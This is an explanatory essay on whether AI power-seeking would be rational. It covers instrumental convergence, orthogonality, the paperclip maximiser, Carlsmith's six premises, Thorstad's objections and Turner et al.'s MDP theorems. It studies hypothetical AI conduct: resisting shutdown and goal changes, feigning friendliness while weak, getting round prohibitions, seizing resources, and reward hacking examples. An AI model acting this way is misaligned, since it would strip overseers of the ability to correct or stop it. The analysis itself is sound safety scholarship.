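# Would it be rational for an AI system to take control of resources? Instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximiser

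## What it would mean for taking control to be rational

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful for achieving them. The standard example is staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can do little for any goal. Other examples are money, computing power and information. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it the wording that most later writers use. Both had artificial intelligence in mind. If almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather and guard resources, then an AI system with a harmless-looking goal might have reason to take resources or authority that humans have not given it and would not give it. An attempt to do this is a *bid for control*. The best-known illustration is the paperclip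 maximiser, an imagined system that takes over the world because its only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

Whether it would be rational for an AI system to take control depends on what "rational" means, and people use the word in at least two ways. A burglar who plans well and gets away with it has acted rationally in one sense, but someone might object, using the word in another sense, that no reasonable person would live like that. Writers on AI mostly mean the first sense, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from readers who assume the second.

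### Goals, means and expected utility

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means to something else it values. An agent is *instrumentally rational* when it chooses the means that best serve its goals, whatever those goals are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. It is instrumentally rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing about quitting.

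Way also notes that if the means to an end would be wicked or crazy, one ought not to take them, however well they would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly distinguishes whether a person ought, or has reason, to have an attitude from whether that attitude fits with her other attitudes. A bid for control could fit an AI system's goals perfectly even if every moral reason counted against it.

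Agents rarely know what their actions will bring about, so they need a way to choose under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that an agent ought to maximise *expected utility*. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total.

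Suppose an AI system runs a furniture workshop, and its only final goal is to maximise the number of chairs. With its current machines, it will make 100 chairs. It could also try to seize the workshop next door. If it succeeds, there will be 300 chairs; if it fails, the owners will switch it off and there will be none. If the system estimates its chance of success at one half, the expected utility of trying is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150. This is more than 100, so trying is instrumentally rational. If the chance is one in five, the expected utility is only 60, and the same system with the same goal should keep to its own workshop. The two options are equally good when the chance of success is one in three.

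Suppose the system also has a second final goal, leaving other people's property alone, and counts any attempt to seize property, successful or not, as a loss of 250 chairs. Even a bid that is certain to succeed is then worth only 300 − 250 = 50, so no odds can make it worthwhile. If the system counted an attempt as a loss of only 150 chairs, a bid would be worthwhile once its chance of success exceeded five in six. In general, if *p* is the chance of success and *c* is the number of chairs an attempt counts as losing, the bid is the better choice when 300*p* − *c* is greater than 100. Whether it is rational to take the neighbour's machines therefore varies between these versions, even though the machines are equally useful for making chairs in all of them.

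Expected utility theory places no restrictions on an agent's goals, so it suits an argument about agents whose goals are unknown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) adopts the theory as the standard assumption in AI safety research, but calls it a substantive one. Some writers defend it by arguing that an agent that violates the theory exposes itself to sure losses, and that sufficiently strong optimisation will therefore remove the violations. Tarsney is sceptical of that defence. There are also disputes about whether the theory covers all rational preferences, such as those of an agent that dislikes risk or cannot assign precise probabilities. So a result about expected-utility maximisers applies to real AI systems only to the extent that they behave like maximisers.

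### Orthogonality and convergence

Bostrom's argument has two parts. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), so that a mind's place on one does not fix its place on the other. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on a beach and calculating the decimals of pi for ever.

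Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how little that includes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan superbly, and an account of what a system will do has to take its planning into account. He can give the same reply if there are objective moral truths, because a system might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them or to care about them.

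Bostrom notes some limits to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have room for very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely engineers are to build any particular one. Bostrom also thought that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

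The second part is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom's sentence begins with things whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many final goals and many situations. It ends by drawing a consequence: "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." He discusses five candidates:

- self-preservation;
- *goal preservation*, which means keeping one's present final goals from being changed;
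- improvement of one's own reasoning and knowledge;
- better technology;
- resources.

Goal preservation is the least familiar of these. An agent that wants chairs can expect fewer of them if it later stops wanting them, so it has a reason now to prevent that change.

An agent can have an instrumental goal without feeling any urge to pursue it. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other plans, yet nobody has a drive to do it. Tarsney points out that many if not all of the candidate instrumental goals are forms of *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Survival gives an agent some power to pursue its goals, and resources and information give it more.

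Summaries of Bostrom's argument about acquiring resources tend to omit its qualifications. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. For an agent without such technology, gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort, and the same may hold for an agent among competitors of similar strength. Bostrom adds that uncertainty about whether other powerful agents exist complicates the reasoning in ways that no one yet fully understands.

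### From "useful" to "would take it all"

Bostrom's sentence relies heavily on the word "implying" to connect two claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs.

*Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would be likely to seek those things to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

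Thorstad uses himself to show how the first claim can hold without the second. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. The third claim is even harder to infer, because it concerns how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad is happy to draw a monthly salary, but far fewer people seek great power when doing so would seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks poor odds of success explain only part of that, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world unattractive in itself.

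The bank example shows that the inference fails, but it doesn't settle how an AI system would behave. Scruples from a human upbringing keep Thorstad from robbing the bank, and the orthogonality thesis allows for planners that have none. The workshop system, with its single goal, had no scruples and would have robbed the bank given decent odds. So the argument depends on which final goals AI systems will have and how much weight they give each one.

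Researchers discuss that question under the name of alignment. Some writers call a system *misaligned* when it has goals that its designers did not intend, and others when it shows behaviour that comes from such goals. In either sense, misalignment can be trivial. Thorstad imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but not worrying. He suggests that misalignment would have to be more drastic to cause a catastrophe. The system might give far too little weight to some forms of human disempowerment, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

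The second fault can arise even if the system's scruples have not weakened. In the workshop example, the strong scruple is worth 250 chairs, and no chance of success justifies a bid for control when the prize is 300 chairs. If the prize grows to 10,000 chairs, the bid becomes worthwhile once the chance of success passes 3.5 per cent. Large enough stakes will outweigh the scruple unless its weight grows with the size of what the system would be taking.

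### The dilemma

Even if a system had such goals, there is a reason to doubt that it would ever take control, and it starts from the system's own competence. In premises:

1. A bid for control will probably succeed only if the system can predict how people will respond, plan around their resistance and foresee the results of its own actions.
2. A system that can do all this can also judge whether the bid is wise.
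3. The bid is unwise.
4. A system that judges a bid to be unwise will not make it.

A system strong enough to take control is therefore probably also able to judge whether it should, and will see that it should refrain. This conclusion doesn't cover clumsy attempts that fail, which might still do a lot of damage.

Versions of this thought are about as old as the modern debate. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, revisits an exchange between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns from photographs to treat smiling faces as a good thing and, once powerful enough, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected in 2006 that the story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore found the objection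 reasonable and went further, arguing that such a system would most likely notice the contradiction in its own design and change itself to be safe. The essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* includes among its frequent questions how a system could be "smart" enough to defeat humanity and "dumb" enough to pursue silly aims.

Hibbard's complaint is about what the AI can recognise. But a system might easily tell the two kinds of face apart and still have a goal that counts both. Whether that system would be making a mistake depends on which of two things "unwise" means in the third premise.

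A bid for control can be unwise because it is *wrong or pointless by standards other than the system's own goals*. Filling a planet with chairs would be pointless, for example, and killing people to do it would be monstrous. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon rely on this sense. According to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, they argue that a superintelligence by definition far exceeds humans in nearly every domain, including ethics, so it would work out that its plan was unethical and adopt a better goal.

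A bid can also be unwise because it is *imprudent by the system's own goals*. The workshop system with a one-in-five chance would be foolish to try, and we can see that without judging what chairs are worth. Even good odds may not make a bid prudent. A reader commenting on the online post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that as taking over the world becomes easier, the gain over a negotiated compromise may also shrink, so even an easy takeover could lose the system more than it gains.

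The dilemma looks stronger than it is when a reader mixes up these senses. In the first sense, the third premise is easy to accept but the fourth needs defence, since a system might agree that humans would call its plan wrong and still carry it out. In the second sense, the fourth premise is close to a truism about instrumentally rational agents, but the third now needs an argument that the bid for control really would be a bad bet.

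There are three possible replies. One is that *intelligence does not change goals*. A clever system would understand the objection to its plan but have no motive to act on it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point in reply to people who expect a smart AI to know what we wanted. The AI may correctly predict that humans would disapprove, but knowing this is different from doing what they want. Häggström argues similarly that a system wondering whether to swap its goal for a better one would have to judge "better" by the goal it already has. Müller and Cannon would deny this.

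Another is that *the bid is prudent*. In the workshop, this required only a chance of success above one in three and no competing scruple. Real cases depend on more factors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an incentive to seek power is never enough, and that one must also ask how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way, what it would lose by failing, and how good its best alternative is. He gives the example of an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She could use the money, but that alone does not make the theft a sensible choice for her.

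The last is that *a system may be good at acting but bad at judging*, which denies the second premise. It might be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at estimating what happens afterwards. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* excludes this possibility at the start by assuming that the attempt is rational from the AI's perspective and that its estimate of its chances is at least decently accurate, though the post allows that one could relax both assumptions. Without the second assumption, the system in the workshop might believe its chance of success is one half when it is really one in five, and so make a bid that is irrational given its goals and the true odds. The owners would switch it off four times out of five, but the other time it would gain the workshop next door.

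## The paperclip maximiser and the informal argument

In a thought experiment that preceded the paperclip maximiser, an AI system is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. To get more computing power, it takes over the Earth's resources and builds more supercomputers. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit this scenario to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the version described in the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, the system turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. That entry names Minsky only as a possible source and cites a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

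Minsky's (1984) epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* describes the general danger but doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis. Minsky expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead tell computers what they want done, leaving the machines to work out how. He warned that the more freedom a machine has in choosing its means, the greater the risk that it misinterprets the goal and nobody notices until too late. He compared this to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and other old stories about wishes. He thought the worst risk would come from goal-achieving programs that keep increasing their own power, because then "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

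The earliest known public mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. A few months later, Bostrom used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to show that a superintelligence need not have human motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might want only to make paperclips and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

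Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different failure in mind. According to GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in a community encyclopaedia, he meant a system whose designers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. In this version, people might ask for something sensible and still get a paperclip maximiser, so they couldn't avoid the danger just by not asking for unlimited paperclips.

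### From more paperclips to no people

Bostrom's 2003 paper describes the start and end of the scenario but little of what happens in between. Later writers filled in the middle, starting from a more exact description of the system. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the system's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The system only has to prefer the plan that it expects to lead to the most paperclips among those it has considered, and it doesn't have to consider every possible plan.

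Paperclips take matter and energy to make, so almost any plan could be changed to yield a few more paperclips by using a little more of both. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, states the general point that if every plan can be improved by using one more joule of energy, the best plan uses every joule within reach. As an illustration, the entry supposes that most of the energy in the reachable stars would be enough for 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips.

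The system also has to keep running, because it can't make paperclips once someone switches it off. It needn't fear death, since survival matters to it only as a way to keep production going, and a successor with the same goal would do just as well. Changing the system's goal would be as bad for production as shutting it down.

A paperclip maximiser would have reason to get rid of people even if it had no hostility towards them. They might switch it off or give it another goal, and they use land, metal and electricity that could go into paperclips. Their bodies also contain atoms that it could use. Bostrom told the Huffington Post in 2014 that such an AI would therefore steer towards a future with a lot of paperclips and no humans.

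So far the system has reason to prefer a world without people, but that doesn't give it reason to attack them, since it could buy its metal and obey the law. Arbital rejects this option for a paperclip maximiser that nobody can oppose, because no lawful plan seems likely to produce anything like 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips, whereas rapid expansion without regard for people might. A plan has to be compared with the best alternative, since almost anything beats doing nothing. The entry gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, which is a poor plan if someone else is selling one for $400.

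The best plan can also change over time. While the system is weak, an open attempt to seize a steelworks would probably end with someone switching it off, so it has reason to look friendly and conceal any hostile plans. According to Arbital, a system can be expected to do both by default once it understands enough of its situation. A paperclip maximiser might then work obediently for years, and its owners could infer very little from this about what it would do with more power.

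### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The argument doesn't depend on the goal being paperclips. Arbital explains why with the example of an explorer who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She can't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but she can be fairly sure that someone built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently is useful for many purposes. Conversely, if we know that a system is good at pursuing goals, we can predict some of what it will do without knowing which goal it has.

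Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, makes these predictions for a robot that plays chess. He argued that without careful design even this robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless its designers specifically counteract it. He derived six of them from the assumption that the system is trying to achieve a goal:

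- It will want to *improve itself*, because a better design helps with everything it does afterwards.
- It will want to *be rational*, in the sense of maximising expected utility, because inconsistent choices waste resources.
- It will try to *preserve its utility function*. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. The agent's future self would destroy the collection it now wants to protect.
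- It will try to *prevent counterfeit utility*, which means registering success without achieving anything, much as a drug can give people pleasure that they have done nothing to earn.
- It will *protect itself*, because a robot that someone has unplugged wins no games. One way to do so is to keep copies in distant places, where no single accident can destroy them all.
- It will *acquire resources and use them efficiently*, because all computation and physical action take space, time, matter and energy.

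A paperclip maximiser doesn't need a separate urge to pursue instrumental goals such as acquiring resources, because it can pursue them simply as ways to make more paperclips. Arbital notes that a maximiser that also valued resources for their own sake might make fewer paperclips, because it might keep steel instead of using it. A maximiser that valued only paperclips wouldn't dismantle a working paperclip factory for parts until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

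Bostrom's 2012 list differs slightly. It includes rationality under better reasoning, omits counterfeit utility and has a separate entry for technology. The table gives the reason for each item and a case where that reason doesn't hold.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with many final goals | A case where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Another agent would pursue the same goal equally well |
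| Goal preservation | A future self with the same goal will go on working for it | Others would treat the agent better if its goals changed |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | The agent makes better choices about every other means | The task is simple and the improvement is expensive |
| Better technology | The agent gets more output from the same input | The research costs more than it would save |
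| Resources | The agent can carry out more and larger projects | The goal needs little, and the agent counts wider effects as a cost |

Goal preservation is the most disputed of these. In 2003 Bostrom mostly saw it as good news. He reasoned that a true friend wants to go on caring about you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly won't deliberately stop being friendly. He recommended building superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal so that this argument would apply. The same design would make a paperclip maximiser resist changes to its goal, so the goal would have to be right the first time.

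### Changing the story

The story assumes that the system has only one goal, that the goal has no upper limit, and that the system values nothing that would count against taking over. It also assumes that the system always picks the plan with the highest expected score and is far more capable than anyone who might stop it.

The paperclip maximiser has one goal and no competing values. The lack of competing values matters more than the number of goals. A system that wants both paperclips and staples has just as much use for the world's metal. People are protected only if the system has a goal that taking the metal would set back. Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a particular oak tree. She won't cut it down for wood, even though doing so would serve most other goals she might have had.

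Arbital warns that it may be hard for designers to add the missing value one prohibition at a time, because a powerful system may switch to the nearest plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. For example, if the designers give it a goal of having an off-switch, it may build successors that have none. This is a good argument against patching a system that still has reason to get round the patches. It is weaker against a system that cares about people for their own sake, which would have no reason to look for a gap.

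Even if the final goal is that exactly one million paperclips exist, the system may have reason to keep using resources after making them. The standard argument, given in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that a rational system never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors might be faulty or it might have miscounted. If it gives success a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, its expected utility is the probability that there are exactly a million paperclips, and another check could always raise that probability a little. Arbital makes a similar point about a system whose goal is to keep a single button pressed. It could use up another star to make the button very slightly more likely to stay down.

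The reply works when the system can gain extra certainty without giving up anything it cares about. Arbital accepts that it fails for a system that has a task it can finish with limited effort and counts wider impact on the world against a plan. That system would probably take only the resources it needed. A system that stops looking once it finds a plan with a 99 per cent chance of success would also have no reason to pursue the last fraction of a per cent. But it might accept any plan that meets that threshold, including a destructive one, so the rule is a weak safeguard by itself.

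Even where the reply works and the system has a use for more resources, seizing them may not be rational. Suppose the system is 99.99 per cent sure that it has a million paperclips. Seizing better instruments from a nearby laboratory would make it 99.999 per cent sure, but if the attempt fails, the owners will melt the paperclips down. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about one in 11,000.

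By contrast, if the original paperclip maximiser has a million paperclips and could have 10<sup>55</sup>, it should gamble all of them on any chance of success better than one in 10<sup>49</sup>. Limiting the goal greatly changes which risks are worth taking, even though extra resources still have some use. The difference shrinks if the million paperclips are already in danger. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the owners will melt them down anyway, and a successful seizure would prevent this, an attempt becomes worthwhile for the AI with the limited goal at a success rate of about 95 per cent.

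The informal argument assumes a maximising agent. Bostrom noted in 2003 that his reasoning about top goals need not apply to humans, who have competing drives, plans and ideals and may have no single top goal. An AI system could be similar. It would also need to know something about itself before it sought more computers. Arbital's example is knowing that it is a program and tends to achieve more on more hardware. But a system could learn the same behaviour without this knowledge if its programmers kept adding hardware, its results improved and training reinforced whatever had led to the upgrade.

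**Overwhelming capability.** Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to thwart any attempt to stop it. It might kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference, and even on an isolated computer it might talk its handlers into letting it out. The story depends on this assumption, because a paperclip maximiser with only the abilities of a competent manager might do best by running a successful paperclip company.

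In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives reasons to expect capability on this scale. It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that adding computing power to an AI is much easier than evolving a larger human brain. It adds that at the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stop at the human level. They are weaker evidence that an AI could take over the world, because AlphaGo Zero could practise by playing an enormous number of games against itself, and an AI cannot rehearse a real takeover that way.

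### What the story can establish

A thought experiment can refute a claim that something is impossible by providing one coherent counterexample. The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the claims that only a malicious machine could be dangerous and that no sensible-sounding task could lead to disaster, provided that the orthogonality thesis is true and a brilliant planner could have such a trivial goal.

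The paperclip story doesn't show how likely the disaster is. According to GreaterWrong, paperclips suited the example partly because nobody is very likely to build such a system, and partly because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. So the fact that real companies wouldn't build a paperclip maximiser is no objection to the story. But the story gives no reason to think that the methods real companies use would produce anything like one.

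Arbital tries to get from one example to a claim about most goals. It proposes taking all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and keeping those that could serve as workable utility functions. A strategy counts as convergent if, intuitively, at least 90 per cent of these functions seem to favour it. Nobody carries out the count, and mathematical versions of the claim are attempts to replace the intuition with a proof. Developers also don't pick goals at random from a list of short programs, so a strategy could suit 90 per cent of the list and almost none of the systems people build. Arbital concedes much of this. Its claim is about the space of possible agents, and it allows that people might succeed in deliberately building AI with limited tasks.

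### Carlsmith's six premises

An estimate of likelihood needs an account of what would have to happen in the real world. Carlsmith supplied one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that he made public in 2021 and posted again in 2022 with an update. He gave each step a probability, on the assumption that the steps before it had already happened. The argument concerns the period up to 2070:

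1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can act on plans (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 per cent).
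6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects (95 per cent).

Carlsmith multiplied these probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, and put the risk at roughly 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The figures are one person's judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who gave every premise 95 per cent would get a total of about 74 per cent. The list lets people who disagree about the total see which premise they disagree about. As Thorstad points out, instrumental convergence plays a part in the third and fourth premises. Power is useful for many goals, which supports the claim that misaligned systems would seek it. If it is also hard to find a useful goal for which power wouldn't help, then aligned systems will be hard to build.

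### How misaligned would a system have to be?

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. He reviews two well-known ways this happens. In *reward mis-specification*, designers reward something that is only roughly what they want. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another system, meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to raise that face by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it.

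In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system does well in training but pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys. Thorstad also grants that misaligned goals can be hard to detect, since AI systems are difficult to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have no reason to reveal it.

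Thorstad denies that errors like these will grow large enough to cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell imagines such an error in which a superintelligence, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more drug trials. Thorstad thinks this might happen if designers had to write the goal as a formula, but language models don't receive their instructions that way. He gave the same aim to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model available, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems, much like humans, will misgeneralise less as they train on a wider range of situations, and that no existing example comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

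GPT-4o showed only that it *knew* what people would object to, and a system can know this without caring. But this doesn't fully answer Thorstad, who suggests that a system with good moral understanding will use it to interpret its instructions, so that "cure cancer quickly" never becomes a goal to pursue regardless of the harm. A full answer has to explain how training might produce a system that understands our values but ends up with other goals. Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story describes such a system but doesn't show that training would produce it. However, a conversation in which a model has no means of infecting anyone is also weak evidence about what a much more powerful model would do if it had the means.

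The lack of examples is also hard to interpret. Thorstad is right that an agent with a bucket on its head is a long way from human disempowerment. But people who expect a catastrophe expect it from systems much more capable than any in his examples, so they wouldn't expect to have seen one yet. They can also argue that the damage can grow even if the error doesn't. A large enough prize outweighs a fixed scruple, as it did in the workshop, and more capable systems can reach larger prizes. Thorstad could reply that a decent system would be more averse to greater harms, as most people are, and the disagreement would then again be about what training instils.

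MIRI is much more confident than Carlsmith that the outcome will be bad. It holds that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current understanding and methods, although it believes a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. Its statement also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who at one point suggested a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent.

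MIRI's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Taking his first two premises as given makes the comparison closer, and his original figures for the other four multiply to about 10 per cent. That is still far below the risk MIRI claims. The evidence about transistors and Go does little to resolve the difference, because it concerns how capable AI will become, not which goals it will have. Thorstad and MIRI disagree most about the third premise. If Thorstad's objection persuaded someone to lower it from 40 to 5 per cent and keep Carlsmith's other original figures, the total risk across all six premises would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would bring the total to only about 12 per cent, so anyone who expects extinction must also think it likely that misaligned systems would seek power and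 that humans would fail to stop them.

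## Mathematical proofs that most goals favour keeping options open

Arbital's figure of 90 per cent of goals rests on intuition, and several researchers have tried to replace it with a proof. The best-known attempt is Turner, Smith and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2021. They studied agents that know exactly how a small artificial world works and always do what is best for their goal. They proved that in many such worlds most goals favour keeping options open, and that an agent patient enough to ignore short-term rewards will usually avoid shutdown.

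### Goals and power in an artificial world

The artificial worlds are *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by receiving rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of *states*, such as the possible positions of a piece on a board. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached its present state. Each state has a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at every time step it spends there. The full list of rewards is the *reward function*, which represents the agent's final goal.

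The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value when γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from that state.

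Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent in that state could do by one goal, so they average it over many goals, with two corrections:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *R* is a reward function, *V*<sub>*R*</sub> is the optimal value under *R*, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it.

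The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). This total is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying it by the fraction always gives 1, the reward per step. So the power of a state is roughly the reward per step that an agent starting there could expect if it were given a random goal and pursued it perfectly.

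Suppose an agent in a corridor can either shut itself down for ever or go through a doorway into a room with three chairs and stay for ever in whichever it likes. In this model the shutdown state has a reward like any other state, and the agent keeps collecting it. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the doorway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

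A very patient agent gets almost all of its total reward from the state where it ends up. Shutdown is one of four possible end states, each equally likely to carry the highest reward, so it is best in one case in four. If γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares the shutdown state with the doorway, so shutdown is best half the time.

### What "most" means

The figure of one in four depends on how the rewards were drawn. To avoid this assumption, Turner and colleagues count permutations, which rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose the four end states carry rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. A patient agent should therefore enter the room under 18 permutations and shut down under six. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers.

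Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each permutation has one ballot. An action is better for "most" reward functions if it never loses the vote, whichever reward function they start from. Ties are allowed, so "most" can mean exactly half. They use this definition in two theorems:

- *States with more options tend to have more power.* If the paths open from state A include a copy of the paths open from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions.
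- *Moving towards more options tends to be optimal.* Suppose one action leads to region A and another to region B, with no other way into either. If the paths through A include a copy of the paths through B, then heading for A is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

A copy has the same layout but different states, like two hotel floors with the same plan. The proofs use the copy to pair reward functions. If a reward function makes B the better choice, swapping the reward of each state in B with that of its counterpart in A gives a new reward function that makes A the better choice. Each reward function that favours B therefore has its own match that favours A, so at least as many favour A as favour B. If A also has useful paths with no counterpart in B, some reward functions will favour A without a match that favours B.

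### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The main example in the paper is a world with two rooms. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and once the agent enters a room, it can never leave. In the right room, it can stay in either of the two further states indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and has to move out of the other immediately.

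The table gives the results for a very patient agent when the rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues supply the formulas for power, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| First move | What the agent can do afterwards | Power | How often this move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.58 | 29% |
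| Right | Stay in whichever of two states is better | 0.67 | 47% |

The left-hand room has less power because its second state is available only every other step. The agent can get the better of two draws on odd steps, worth 2/3 on average, but only a single draw, worth 1/2 on average, on even steps. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room plus an extra option, so the theorems apply to that comparison however patient the agent is.

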